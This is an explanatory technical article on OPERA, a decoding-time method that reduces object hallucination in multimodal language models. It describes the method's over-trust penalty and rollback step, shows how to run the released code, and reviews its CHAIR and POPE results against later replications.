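# OPERA: a decoding method for reducing hallucination in multimodal language models

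## What OPERA is and the idea behind it

OPERA is a method for reducing hallucination in multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Hallucination here means text that contradicts the image, such as a mention of an object that is not in it. OPERA changes only the decoding, the procedure that turns the model's scores for possible next words into finished text. It needs no retraining and no second model to check the answer. The name stands for the method's two parts, an over-trust penalty and a rollback step called retrospection-allocation.

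Nine researchers developed OPERA. The first author, Qidong Huang, of the Anhui Province Key Laboratory of Digital Security at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), did the work as an intern at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu are at the same USTC laboratory. Xiaoyi Dong is at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the other five (Pan Zhang, Bin Wang, Conghui He, Jiaqi Wang and Dahua Lin) are at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Dong and Weiming Zhang are the corresponding authors. The team posted *OPERA* (2023) on 29 November 2023, revised it until March 2024 and published it that June at CVPR, a large annual computer vision conference, where it was named a "Highlight", a distinction for posters. According to the opening slides of CVPR (2024), the conference accepted 2,719 of 11,532 submissions. Of the accepted papers, 324 (about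 12%) were Highlights and another 90 were selected as talks.

Multimodal language models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model from 2023, to describe a photograph of a blue bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal. With an ordinary decoding method, the model described the bowl and a spoon, then added a bottle on the left of the table, a cup towards the top right corner and a book on the right. Huang and colleagues present these last three objects as hallucinations. They are plausible, so a reader without the picture could not tell them from the real ones. With OPERA, the model began in almost the same words but went on to describe how the bananas lay in the bowl. Huang and colleagues say the main worry with multimodal models is whether an answer is faithful to the user's picture, whereas with text-only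 models it is whether the answer fits the facts of the world.

### How a multimodal model of 2023 takes in a picture

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and inside the model each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. To feed a picture into such a model, designers in 2023 put two components in front of it. A vision encoder, which has already learned from a large stock of images, turns patches of the picture into vectors. A connector then converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which describes the original LLaVA model, the connector is a single matrix:

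H_v = W · Z_v

Here Z_v is the encoder's output, W is a matrix learned in training, and H_v is the resulting sequence of image tokens. The language model then processes image tokens and word tokens in the same way.

The number of image tokens varies a lot between models. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a small two-layer network as its connector and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) places an extra network, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model to condense the whole image into 32 tokens.

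Both designs place the image before the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes LLaVA's image tokens as a prefix to the written instruction, and MiniGPT-4's prompt template has the same order. If a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a ten-token prompt, then, ignoring formatting markers, the image fills positions 1 to 576, the prompt fills 577 to 586, and the answer starts at 587. The model generates one token at a time, adding each to the sequence before generating the next, until it produces an end marker. By the hundredth token of the answer, 99 tokens of the model's own text separate that token from the prompt.

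### Attention weights and logits

To work out what comes next, the model lets each token draw information from itself and from the tokens before it, in unequal amounts. An attention weight is the share that one token gives to one earlier token. The model computes two vectors for this purpose, a query for the token that is drawing information and a key for each token it might draw on. It multiplies the query with every key, scales the results and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

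ω = softmax(QKᵀ / √D)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and D is the length of each query and key vector. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a token in the answer that gives 0.4 to one full stop has 0.6 left for everything else, including all 576 image tokens. A model repeats this calculation in many parallel "heads" in every layer, so each token has many sets of weights.

The last layer leads to a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities too:

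p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtract 2 from the first logit, and the first token falls to 0.21 while the second rises to 0.58 and takes the lead. OPERA's penalty is a subtraction of this kind.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

A decoding method uses the model's token probabilities to choose the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it cannot go back if a token that looks good at first leads to a poor continuation. Beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, and returns the one with the best total score at the end.

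Suppose that a description has reached "The bowl is on a", that the model gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and "wooden" 0.4, and that the search keeps two beams. Each beam then proposes its two most probable continuations:

| Continuation | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| table, with | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | yes |
| table, and | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | no |
| wooden, table | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | yes |
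| wooden, board | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | no |

Greedy decoding would have kept only "table" at the first step. Beam search keeps both "wooden table", which is the more probable pair, and "table with", then continues from both. Huang and colleagues use five beams by default for both OPERA and the plain beam search they compare it with.

A better search does not make a description more accurate, however, because beam search looks for text to which the model assigns a high probability. If "bottle" has a high probability because bottles often stand on tables, the description may well include a bottle that is not in the image. Beam search produced the earlier description of the bowl, with its invented bottle, cup and book.

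### The summary-token hypothesis

Huang and colleagues arrived at their explanation by plotting attention maps of finished descriptions. An attention map is a grid with one row for each token and one column for each token it can draw on. When many later tokens attend strongly to the same earlier one, a vertical stripe appears in that token's column. They found such stripes repeatedly, often on tokens with little content of their own, such as full stops and quotation marks. Hallucinated passages often began soon after a stripe. In one example, the model InstructBLIP describes a young man on a skateboard in a residential area. It ends a sentence with "away from him" and a full stop, and in the next sentence it mentions two parked cars that are not in the picture.

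Huang and colleagues hypothesise that a full stop attracts so much attention because it acts as a summary token, gathering the important information from the text before it for later tokens to draw on. They point to a similar finding about text-only models in *Label Words are Anchors* (2023). That paper studied in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few worked examples with their labels, followed by a new case for the model to label. The label words collected information from the examples around them in the early layers, and the model extracted that information from the label words in the deep layers to make its prediction. The parallel is suggestive but not exact, because a label is the answer to a worked example and so has an obvious later use, whereas a full stop has no comparable meaning in an image description.

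The image tokens are at the very front of the sequence, and a single summary token cannot hold all the dense detail of the context before it. As the answer gets longer, information about the picture passes through one summary token after another and, according to the authors, weakens along the way. They claim that later tokens attend strongly to the nearby summary and neglect the image, even though the architecture lets every answer token attend directly to every image token. They call this "over-trust", meaning too much attention on a few summary tokens at the expense of the rest.

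When the model gets little information from the picture, it relies on associations it learned in training. Huang and colleagues' standard example is a description that mentions a road and then adds cars that aren't there. In their supplementary material, they trace this to a strong learned association between "road" and "cars". On this view, the summary token passes on the road without the detail that would have shown it was empty, and the association then leads the model to add cars.

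The stripes are visible in a plot of the attention weights. Researchers have inferred that the token under a stripe stores a summary and that relying on it causes the error, but later researchers have disputed these inferences. If the hypothesis is right, hallucinations should become more frequent as summary tokens accumulate. Earlier measurements are consistent with this. When Zhu and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 for short descriptions, which averaged about 29 words, 7.2% of the objects it mentioned were invented. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the average rose to 175 words and the share to 9.6%. But a longer description also has to move on from the obvious objects to small and doubtful ones, so the increase doesn't show that summary tokens are the cause.

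Huang and colleagues name weak vision as another likely cause of hallucination, besides summary tokens. A model may confuse objects of similar shape or colour, or miss detail in a low-resolution image. A decoding method can do little about these errors because they are already present in what the model extracts from the picture.

The hypothesis also explains why OPERA has two parts. If heavy attention to one summary token causes hallucination, an over-trust penalty can reduce it by lowering the scores of candidates that continue the stripe. But the stripe becomes visible only after several later tokens have attended to the summary token, and by then every beam may already contain the invented object. In such cases, OPERA returns to the summary token and chooses a different token to follow it.

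### Why change only the decoding

Most remedies available in 2023 were more expensive than OPERA. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers either trained models on large amounts of additional data, which added annotation costs, or used external knowledge or more powerful outside models.

The development of the models themselves gives some idea of the effort involved. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 1.2 million examples, which took roughly 26 hours on eight A100s, graphics processors for data centres. They also found that a version with higher image resolution hallucinated less, but this required building and training a new model. To get good, detailed image descriptions for MiniGPT-4, Zhu and colleagues had an early version of the model describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to repair the text and checked the results by hand. This left about 3,500 usable pairs of images and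 descriptions. The data made the model far more fluent, but the finished MiniGPT-4 still described white tablecloths in a picture that had none. Zhu and colleagues suggested two possible remedies, reinforcement learning with feedback from AI and a module to detect hallucinations, which would have required more training and an additional component.

A change to decoding avoids all of this. It works on an existing model, and the user can switch it on or off for each request. A precedent in text-only models was DoLa, a decoding method from September 2023 that compares the logits from a late layer with those from earlier layers to favour factual answers. OPERA's novelty was to take its signal from the model's attention to its own text. Huang and colleagues tried it on four models with quite different connectors (InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra) without retraining any of them.

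The authors call OPERA a "nearly free lunch". It needs no training, but the model extends five partial texts where greedy decoding extends one, and a rollback discards tokens that the model has already computed. OPERA also needs the attention weights and logits at every step, so it suits people who run an open model on their own hardware. It cannot be used with a commercial model through an interface that returns only finished text.

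## How to run OPERA, step by step

OPERA adds its penalty and its rollback to ordinary beam search. Both rely on the same measurement of the stripes in the attention map.

### Measuring a stripe

The calculation uses the attention weights of the model's last layer and covers only the k most recent tokens of the answer. This window excludes image and prompt tokens because the stripes form on text the model has written. For each pair of tokens, Huang and colleagues keep the largest weight from any head, which they take as a sign of the model's confidence, and then renormalise the weights. They do not specify whether the weights should add up to 1 over the window or over all earlier tokens.

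The result is a square grid. The entry ω_{i,j} in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to the earlier token j. (The paper's wording swaps the two tokens, but only this reading fits its formulas.) A token cannot attend to later tokens, so everything above the diagonal is zero. OPERA multiplies each remaining entry by a scale factor σ = 50, then multiplies the entries in each column together, from the diagonal down to the latest token, t − 1:

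S_j = ∏ σω_{i,j}, for i = j, …, t − 1

The largest of these column products is φ, the measure of over-trust:

φ = max_j S_j

Because OPERA multiplies the weights in a column instead of adding them, a column scores highly only if nearly every later token attends to it. If a single token in the middle of a stripe gives the full stop a weight of 0.001, it multiplies the column's score by 0.05.

The scale factor is necessary because attention weights are below 1. Without it, every additional row would shrink the product, so a long stripe would score lower than a short one. With σ = 50, an additional row increases the product if its weight is above 1/50, or 0.02, and shrinks it if the weight is lower. Ten weights of 0.05 give 2.5¹⁰, about 9,500, while ten weights of 0.01 give 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001.

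### Penalising each candidate

For each beam, OPERA takes the N_can tokens with the highest logits, five by default. It adds each of them to the text in turn and runs the model to find out how that token distributes its attention. This adds one row to the grid, from which OPERA calculates a separate φ for each candidate v. It then subtracts the penalty from the candidate's logit z_v:

z′_v = z_v − αφ_v

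The penalty weight α is 1 by default. A softmax over the candidates turns the new scores into probabilities.

OPERA has to calculate φ separately for each candidate, including that candidate's own attention, because the penalty can change the choice within a beam only if it differs between candidates. Calculating φ once per beam, before adding any candidate, would take less computation, but it would subtract the same amount from every logit. This multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, e^(−αφ), which cancels out. With five beams and five candidates per beam, the model therefore has to process 25 possible continuations at every step, whereas plain beam search processes five.

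Huang and colleagues limit the number of candidates partly to save this time and partly to keep the penalty from pushing the model towards unreasonable words. After a long stripe, φ can reach the thousands, while the logits of plausible candidates may differ by only a few points. OPERA then picks the candidate with the least attention to the stripe, almost regardless of its logit, and only the short list of candidates keeps the text sensible.

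According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty also accumulates in each beam's score, so a partial text that keeps extending a stripe gradually falls in the ranking.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A description has reached "A road runs past a field. There are". The full stop gives itself a weight of 0.03, "There" gives it 0.04 and "are" gives it 0.02. Multiplied by 50, these weights become 1.5, 2 and 1, so the column product at the full stop is 3.0. Two candidates compete for the next position, and the full stop's column remains the largest with either of them:

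| Candidate | Logit | Attention to the full stop | φ | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cars | 16 | 0.05 | 3.0 × 50 × 0.05 = 7.5 | 8.5 |
| trees | 12 | 0.015 | 3.0 × 50 × 0.015 = 2.25 | 9.75 |

Before the penalty, "cars" had about 98% of the probability shared between the two words. After it, "trees" has about 78%. The continuation with "cars" may still remain in a lower-ranked beam, but its column product is now 7.5, so its penalty will be heavier at the next step if the stripe continues.

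This calculation does not involve the picture. If the photograph shows cars and no trees, the penalty has replaced a correct word with a wrong one. The method assumes that strong attention to a summary token usually accompanies hallucination, so it will sometimes penalise a correct word.

### Rolling back

The penalty often comes too late because a stripe takes several tokens to form, and Huang and colleagues found that hallucinations often start within the first ten tokens after the summary token.

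Retrospection-allocation deals with this case as follows:

1. After each new token, record the position of the column with the largest product.
2. Among the positions recorded for the last l tokens, find the most frequent one, s, and count how often it occurs.
3. If the count is at least r = 15, treat token s as the summary token and delete everything after it.
4. Choose a new next token from the candidates, excluding the one that followed s before.

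By default, l equals the window length k, and l must be greater than r, so the window must be longer than 15 tokens. Huang and colleagues give no number for k. They count positions instead of setting a limit on φ because the size of φ varies between models, and the position of the largest column is easier to compare.

In the example, suppose the model writes a long sentence about parked cars, and the full stop before it has the largest column at 15 of the sentence's tokens. OPERA deletes the sentence and excludes its first token, "There", but not "cars". The model might then write about the field, but it might also begin "Several cars" and repeat the mistake.

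The search may therefore need to roll back to the same place more than once. Huang and colleagues allow this up to β = 5 times, after which OPERA goes back one token further and also replaces the summary token. Except in this step, each rollback point must be at or after the previous one. Without these limits, the search could keep deleting and rewriting the same passage.

Rollback can also stop a model from repeating itself. In one example from Huang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 with beam search described an oven with its door open, then repeated one sentence about its clean white interior until the text was cut off. The attention map of the repeated sentences showed stripes at regular intervals. With OPERA, the description ended after its first sentence. Huang and colleagues explain that rollback lets the model choose a different token, including the one that ends the answer.

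The method fails when a learned association is so strong that none of the alternative candidates is suitable. It also does little for short answers, because a rollback requires a count of 15, and therefore at least 15 tokens, and the penalty has little text in which to detect a stripe. Huang and colleagues report only marginal gains for answers of fewer than ten tokens and suggest that a more sensitive measure might help.

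### Choosing the settings

Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and then varied the settings one at a time. The table gives CHAIR_S, the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object, so lower is better. The defaults are N_can = 5, σ = 50, α = 1 and r = 15.

| Setting | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
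| Rollback only | 50.0 | 27.3 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Penalty only | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| Both, default settings | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| N_can = 2 | 43.8 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 43.0 |
| N_can = 8 | 49.6 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| σ = 40 | 47.6 | 27.8 | 46.9 | 45.4 |
| σ = 60 | 44.0 | 26.6 | 44.5 | 33.8 |
| r = 5 | 52.0 | 24.9 | 45.0 | 40.2 |
| r = 25 | 41.8 | 27.6 | 45.0 | 40.0 |

Each part helps on its own, and on three of the four models the penalty helps more than the rollback. On Shikra, the combination is clearly better than either part. On LLaVA-1.5, adding the rollback to the penalty gains only 0.6 points, or three descriptions in a test of 500 images. The improvement also depends on the measure. On MiniGPT-4, fewer descriptions contained an invented object with the full method than with plain beam search, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented was 9.5% with both.

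The number of candidates has a large effect, and the best number depends on the model. LLaVA-1.5 does best with two, and with eight it loses all of its gain over beam search. Shikra's score improves from 43.0 with two candidates to 33.3 with eight. Huang and colleagues argue that too few candidates leave the rollback without good alternatives, while too many bring in words that don't fit the text. This explains both failures but doesn't predict which one will affect a new model.

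The OPERA paper recommends a rollback threshold of r = 15, saying that InstructBLIP does best at 25 and the other three models at 15. Its reported scores only partly support this. MiniGPT-4 has its lowest (best) score at r = 5, Shikra does very slightly better at 10 than at 15 (36.0 against 36.2), and LLaVA-1.5 hardly changes with the threshold. The choice matters for InstructBLIP, which loses more than half of its gain over beam search at a threshold of 5. A low threshold probably triggers rollbacks on ordinary short-lived stripes, so the search discards good text.

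For σ, Huang and colleagues recommend trying values between roughly 40 and 60. They suggest that the best value depends on the number of image tokens, because attention weights sum to 1 and 576 image tokens leave less attention for each token than 32 do. This reasoning holds only if they renormalise over the whole sequence and not just the window. The results do not clearly support it. Shikra benefits strongly from a higher σ, but LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image tokens, scores almost the same at 50 and 60 and worse at 55.

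The penalty weight makes less difference. Huang and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 10, and the scores of InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 stayed within three points, without consistently rising or falling as α increased. Shikra's ranged from 35.4 to 40.2. The column products may explain why α has little effect. If φ is either close to zero or in the thousands, making it ten times larger or smaller rarely changes which candidate is chosen.

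Someone adapting OPERA to another model should therefore start with the number of candidates and the threshold. It is best to tune them on one set of images and measure the result on another. Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same images for both, since their scores at the default settings in these comparisons are identical to their main results.

### Running the released code

The official code is a modified copy of version 4.29.2 of transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running language models. The user creates the software environment that Huang and colleagues specify, installs the modified library in it and then calls the usual text-generation function with some extra arguments:

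| Setting | Argument | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Number of beams | `num_beams` | 5 |
| Candidates per beam, N_can | `num_attn_candidates` | 5 |
| Scale factor, σ | `scale_factor` | 50 |
| Penalty weight, α | `penalty_weights` | 1 |
| Rollback threshold, r | `threshold` | 15 |

The user also sets `opera_decoding` to true and turns off random sampling. The documented call has no argument for the window length or the rollback limit β.

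The code supports InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra. Newer models often need a newer version of transformers, in which case the user has to transfer OPERA by hand. Huang and colleagues say this means adding OPERA's arguments and a short block of code to the generation function, then copying over the decoding function, which is about 560 lines long. The model must also expose its attention weights. As of June 2026, Huang and colleagues had not updated the code since August 2024, so conflicts with current software are likely.

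OPERA does not detect where the image, prompt and answer are in the sequence, so the user supplies three positions in `key_position`: the first image token, the last image token and the start of the answer. Positions count from zero, so for a LLaVA-1.5 input with 576 image tokens followed by a ten-token prompt, the values would be 0, 575 and 586. Any system text or formatting markers before the image shift all three. If the answer position is too low, the window would include prompt tokens, and OPERA could wrongly treat one of them as a summary token.

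Huang and colleagues also offer a "more efficient" setting, with r = 25 and one candidate per beam. It cuts the continuations per step from 25 to five, but it removes most of the method as the paper describes it. With a single candidate, the penalty cannot replace "cars" with "trees" and can at most change the ranking of the beams. A rollback also has no second candidate to choose in the same beam. The published comparisons do not cover this setting, because they use at least two candidates and their run with r = 25 used five.

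*Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the released code also rewards attention to the image while the model generates the first ten tokens, a step missing from the OPERA paper's formulas. The code's required inputs are consistent with this report, because they include the positions of the image tokens, which such a reward would need. The formulas need only the position where the answer starts. If Huang and colleagues obtained their results with this code, part of the improvement they attribute to the penalty may come from the reward.

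The difference matters most for short answers, which may end within the ten tokens. Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about actions, such as whether someone in the picture is washing a cup. When the question named the object, accuracy was 52.2% with beam search and 42.5% with OPERA. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. They also found that when the correct answer was "no", models that wrongly answered "yes" tended to give more attention to the image, so a reward for such attention could make these errors more frequent. They did not compare OPERA with and without the reward, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to the drop.

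## How to tell whether OPERA reduces hallucination

To test OPERA, researchers usually have a model describe the same photographs with and without it, then count the objects in the descriptions that aren't in the photographs. The result depends on the length of the descriptions, the decoding method OPERA is compared with, and the images in the sample. Published figures for the same model therefore differ widely.

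### CHAIR and POPE

The most common count is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It uses photographs from COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 images with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. A program finds the words in a description that name one of these 80 kinds and checks them against the photograph's labels. If the labels do not include an object, the program counts it as invented. This gives CHAIR_S, which the previous section used to compare settings, and a second score, CHAIR_I:

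CHAIR_S = descriptions with at least one invented object / all descriptions

CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

The OPERA paper swaps these two formulas in both the preprint and the conference version. But its results follow the usual definitions. Huang and colleagues tested 500 descriptions per model, and every CHAIR_S value in their main results is a multiple of 0.2%, which is one description in 500. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival method, also swaps the two meanings.

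For the bowl of bananas and oatmeal, LLaVA-1.5 with beam search mentioned seven objects of the 80 kinds: a bowl, bananas, a table, a spoon, a bottle, a cup and a book. If the labels include the first four but not the last three, three of the seven objects are invented, so CHAIR_I is 43% and the description counts as one failure towards CHAIR_S. OPERA's description mentions only the first four, so it would score zero on both.

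CHAIR does not count wrong colours, wrong positions or invented objects outside the 80 kinds. In another example from Huang and colleagues, InstructBLIP with beam search described a polar bear in the water with a carrot, then added leaves, sticks and small rocks. CHAIR would ignore these additions even if they were invented, because COCO has no labels for them. A description can also get a worse score for correctly mentioning an object, such as a cup, that the annotators overlooked.

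POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" The absent objects come from three sources: a random draw, the most frequent objects in the dataset, and objects that often appear together with those in the picture. Researchers usually report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of objects in the picture for which the model answers "yes". A model that says "yes" too readily can still get a fairly high F1. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, so it is worth checking accuracy too.

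### The original results

Huang and colleagues tested four models with about seven billion parameters each. They drew 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set and asked for a detailed description of each, once with a limit of 512 tokens and once with a limit of 64. These are the CHAIR_S percentages:

| Limit and decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
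| 512 tokens, greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| 512 tokens, beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| 512 tokens, OPERA | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| 64 tokens, greedy | 30.0 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| 64 tokens, beam search | 21.4 | 23.6 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| 64 tokens, OPERA | 16.6 | 22.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

OPERA has the lowest score in every column at both lengths, even when DoLa and random sampling are included. Its CHAIR_I results are less favourable. On MiniGPT-4 with the 64-token limit, CHAIR_I was 7.8% with beam search and 8.2% with OPERA.

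These figures don't consistently show a larger benefit from OPERA on long text, where the authors say it is strongest. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's CHAIR_S was about 9% lower than beam search's with the long limit and 24% lower with the short one. MiniGPT-4 was the only model with a clearly larger relative gain on long descriptions.

Because CHAIR covers only objects, Huang and colleagues added two tests with AI judges. In one, GPT-4 compared each sentence with the detailed notes that another dataset, Visual Genome, provides for the image, and checked for errors of number, colour, location and activity as well as objects. The researchers highlighted that the share of hallucinated sentences was about 30% lower with OPERA than with greedy decoding. OPERA's descriptions were also slightly shorter, which they attributed to the reduction in hallucinated content.

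In the other test, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, was given the picture and two descriptions, one from beam search and one from OPERA, and scored both out of ten. OPERA raised the correctness score on all four models, including from 5.53 to 6.32 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 5.29 to 6.87 on MiniGPT-4. Detail scores hardly changed. The large gain on MiniGPT-4 is surprising, since OPERA left that model's CHAIR_I unchanged on long descriptions. GPT-4V may have given higher scores for improvements that CHAIR doesn't measure or for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and no human judges checked its scores.

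The text stayed readable with OPERA. On 1,000 COCO images, GPT-4 rated the grammar of LLaVA-1.5's text 9.54 out of ten with both OPERA and beam search, and its fluency 8.93 with OPERA and 8.95 with beam search. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 11.67 with OPERA, between beam search (11.11) and greedy decoding (12.72). On MMBench, a general test of multimodal models, OPERA and beam search both scored 64.4.

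On POPE, OPERA's F1 score was only 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than beam search's on three models, and 3 points higher on MiniGPT-4 (73.3 against 70.3). Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains to OPERA's known weakness on short answers.

### Chance, baselines and length

A rate measured on 500 descriptions has considerable sampling error. The standard error of a rate p measured on n descriptions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a CHAIR_S of 45% has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/500), or about 2.2 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the samples are independent.

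On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's gain over greedy decoding is 0.4 points, or two descriptions, which chance could easily produce. Its gain over beam search is 4.2 points, about 1.3 standard errors, which is at best weak evidence of an improvement. On Shikra, OPERA gains 19.6 points over greedy decoding and 14.2 over beam search, and chance is very unlikely to explain either gain.

Anyone running the test can get a more precise answer by using the same images for both methods and counting how many descriptions improve and how many get worse. Suppose OPERA removes every invented object from 71 descriptions and introduces one into 50 others that had none. The net gain is 21 descriptions, or 4.2 points, with a standard error of about √(71 + 50) = 11 descriptions, so the evidence is borderline. If OPERA fixed 26 descriptions and spoiled five, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be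 only about 5.6 descriptions and the evidence would be much stronger. The published totals don't allow this calculation.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the sample. OPERA builds on beam search, so a comparison with greedy decoding or random sampling also includes the effect of beam search alone. In an extreme case, MiniGPT-4's F1 on POPE rose from 58.5 with greedy decoding to 73.3 with OPERA, but plain beam search already reached 70.3. On LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions, the bias is reversed. Beam search did worse than greedy decoding, so OPERA appears to help only when compared with beam search. A fair test needs both greedy decoding, to show what the user gains overall, and beam search with the same number of beams, to show what OPERA adds.

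The third problem is that shorter descriptions can lower CHAIR. Huang and colleagues split the descriptions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and found that CHAIR was higher in passages that came after more of these tokens. Whatever the cause, a model that stops early will avoid the passages where CHAIR is highest. In the breakfast-bowl example, beam search produced 98 words and OPERA produced 68. All three invented objects were in beam search's second paragraph. Deleting that paragraph would have brought CHAIR to zero without using OPERA or losing any of the four real objects.

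CHAIR therefore needs a second score for what the description leaves out. Recall is the share of the labelled objects that the description mentions. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of mentioned objects that are really in the picture. Anand and colleagues report that ClearSight, another decoding-time method, cut CHAIR_S on the model Qwen2-VL from 33.2% to 13.5%, which looks excellent on its own, but recall also fell from 68.1% to 38.2%.

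A simple control is to shorten the baseline's descriptions until their recall matches OPERA's and then compare CHAIR. *KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots precision against recall for ordinary decoding by varying the number of sentences, but leaves out OPERA.

### Later measurements

Most later figures come from researchers who were promoting methods of their own and ran OPERA for comparison. They had less reason to find good settings for OPERA than for their own method, so a poor result may partly reflect the set-up. Their tests are still valuable because they cover other models and report recall or F1. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, also repeated each test three times with fresh samples of 500 images and included beam search. The table shows CHAIR_S in percent:

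| Tested by | Baseline | Model | Baseline score | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | greedy | LLaVA-1.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| | | MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| | | InstructBLIP | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| Anand and colleagues | sampling | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 57.0 | 49.1 |
| | | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| | | LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4 | 35.5 |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Han and colleagues | beam search | LLaVA-1.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
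| | | MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| | | mPLUG-Owl2 | 19.3 | 17.7 |

Jiang and colleagues report the least favourable results. On LLaVA-1.5, the increase is within the noise, and F1 improved from 77.5 to 78.6. On InstructBLIP, the increase is about two standard errors, and F1 fell from 71.6 to 69.2. This contradicts the original paper, in which OPERA brought InstructBLIP down to 46.4%. Both tests used 500 COCO images, the same token limit and nearly the same prompt. The gap of more than 20 points is too large for chance, so the set-ups must differ in some other way. The difference may be in the decoding, since Jiang and colleagues describe all models as decoding greedily, whereas OPERA usually uses five beams.

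Han and colleagues found that OPERA made small improvements over beam search, of 0.7 to 2.2 points, on all three models. The spread across their three runs was about 1 to 2.5 points, so no single result is convincing, although OPERA did better on every model. On LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding scored 21.9%, and beam search alone accounted for 3.2 of the 3.9 points between greedy decoding and OPERA.

The results of Anand and colleagues resolve the concern about length, at least for LLaVA-1.5. With OPERA, the smaller version mentioned more of the real objects than with sampling (78.5% against 75.0%) and invented fewer. But while OPERA reduced hallucination by 7.9 points relative to sampling on that model, it did so by only about two points on the larger version and on the newer LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. On the two newer models, CHAIR_I did not improve. Changing the model reduced hallucination more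 than changing the decoding method did. With plain sampling, Qwen2-VL's CHAIR_S was 24 points lower than that of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, although its recall was also seven points lower.

LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL both date from 2024. Anand and colleagues did not test Qwen2-VL's successors, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, so even the small gain on Qwen2-VL may not carry over to them.

Scores from different papers should not be ranked together, even when the papers use the same model and token limit. Two papers tested LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 128 tokens. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a CHAIR_S of 52.6% for OPERA and 55.0% for regular decoding. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) reports 17.5% for OPERA and 20.4% for greedy decoding. The improvement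 is nearly the same in both, but OPERA's scores differ by 35 points. The second paper's text and table also give different values for the CHAIR_S of its own method.

### Short answers and questions about actions

OPERA looks better on some short-answer tests than in the original POPE results. *CoFi-Dec* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a part of the MME benchmark that asks about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. LLaVA-1.5 scored 562.5 out of 800 with regular decoding and 598.3 with OPERA. But regular decoding here means random sampling, which sometimes picks "no" even when the model assigns "yes" a higher probability. Any method that removes this randomness should improve the score, so the result is little evidence that the penalty or the rollback helps.

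Wang and colleagues found that OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores on yes-or-no questions about actions. The score fell by almost ten points when the questions named the object, as described earlier, and from 59.2% to 54.5% when they named only the action, as in "Is someone eating something?" In both cases, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that nearly all of the additional errors were wrong "yes" answers, which LLaVA-1.5 already gave far too often on this test without OPERA.

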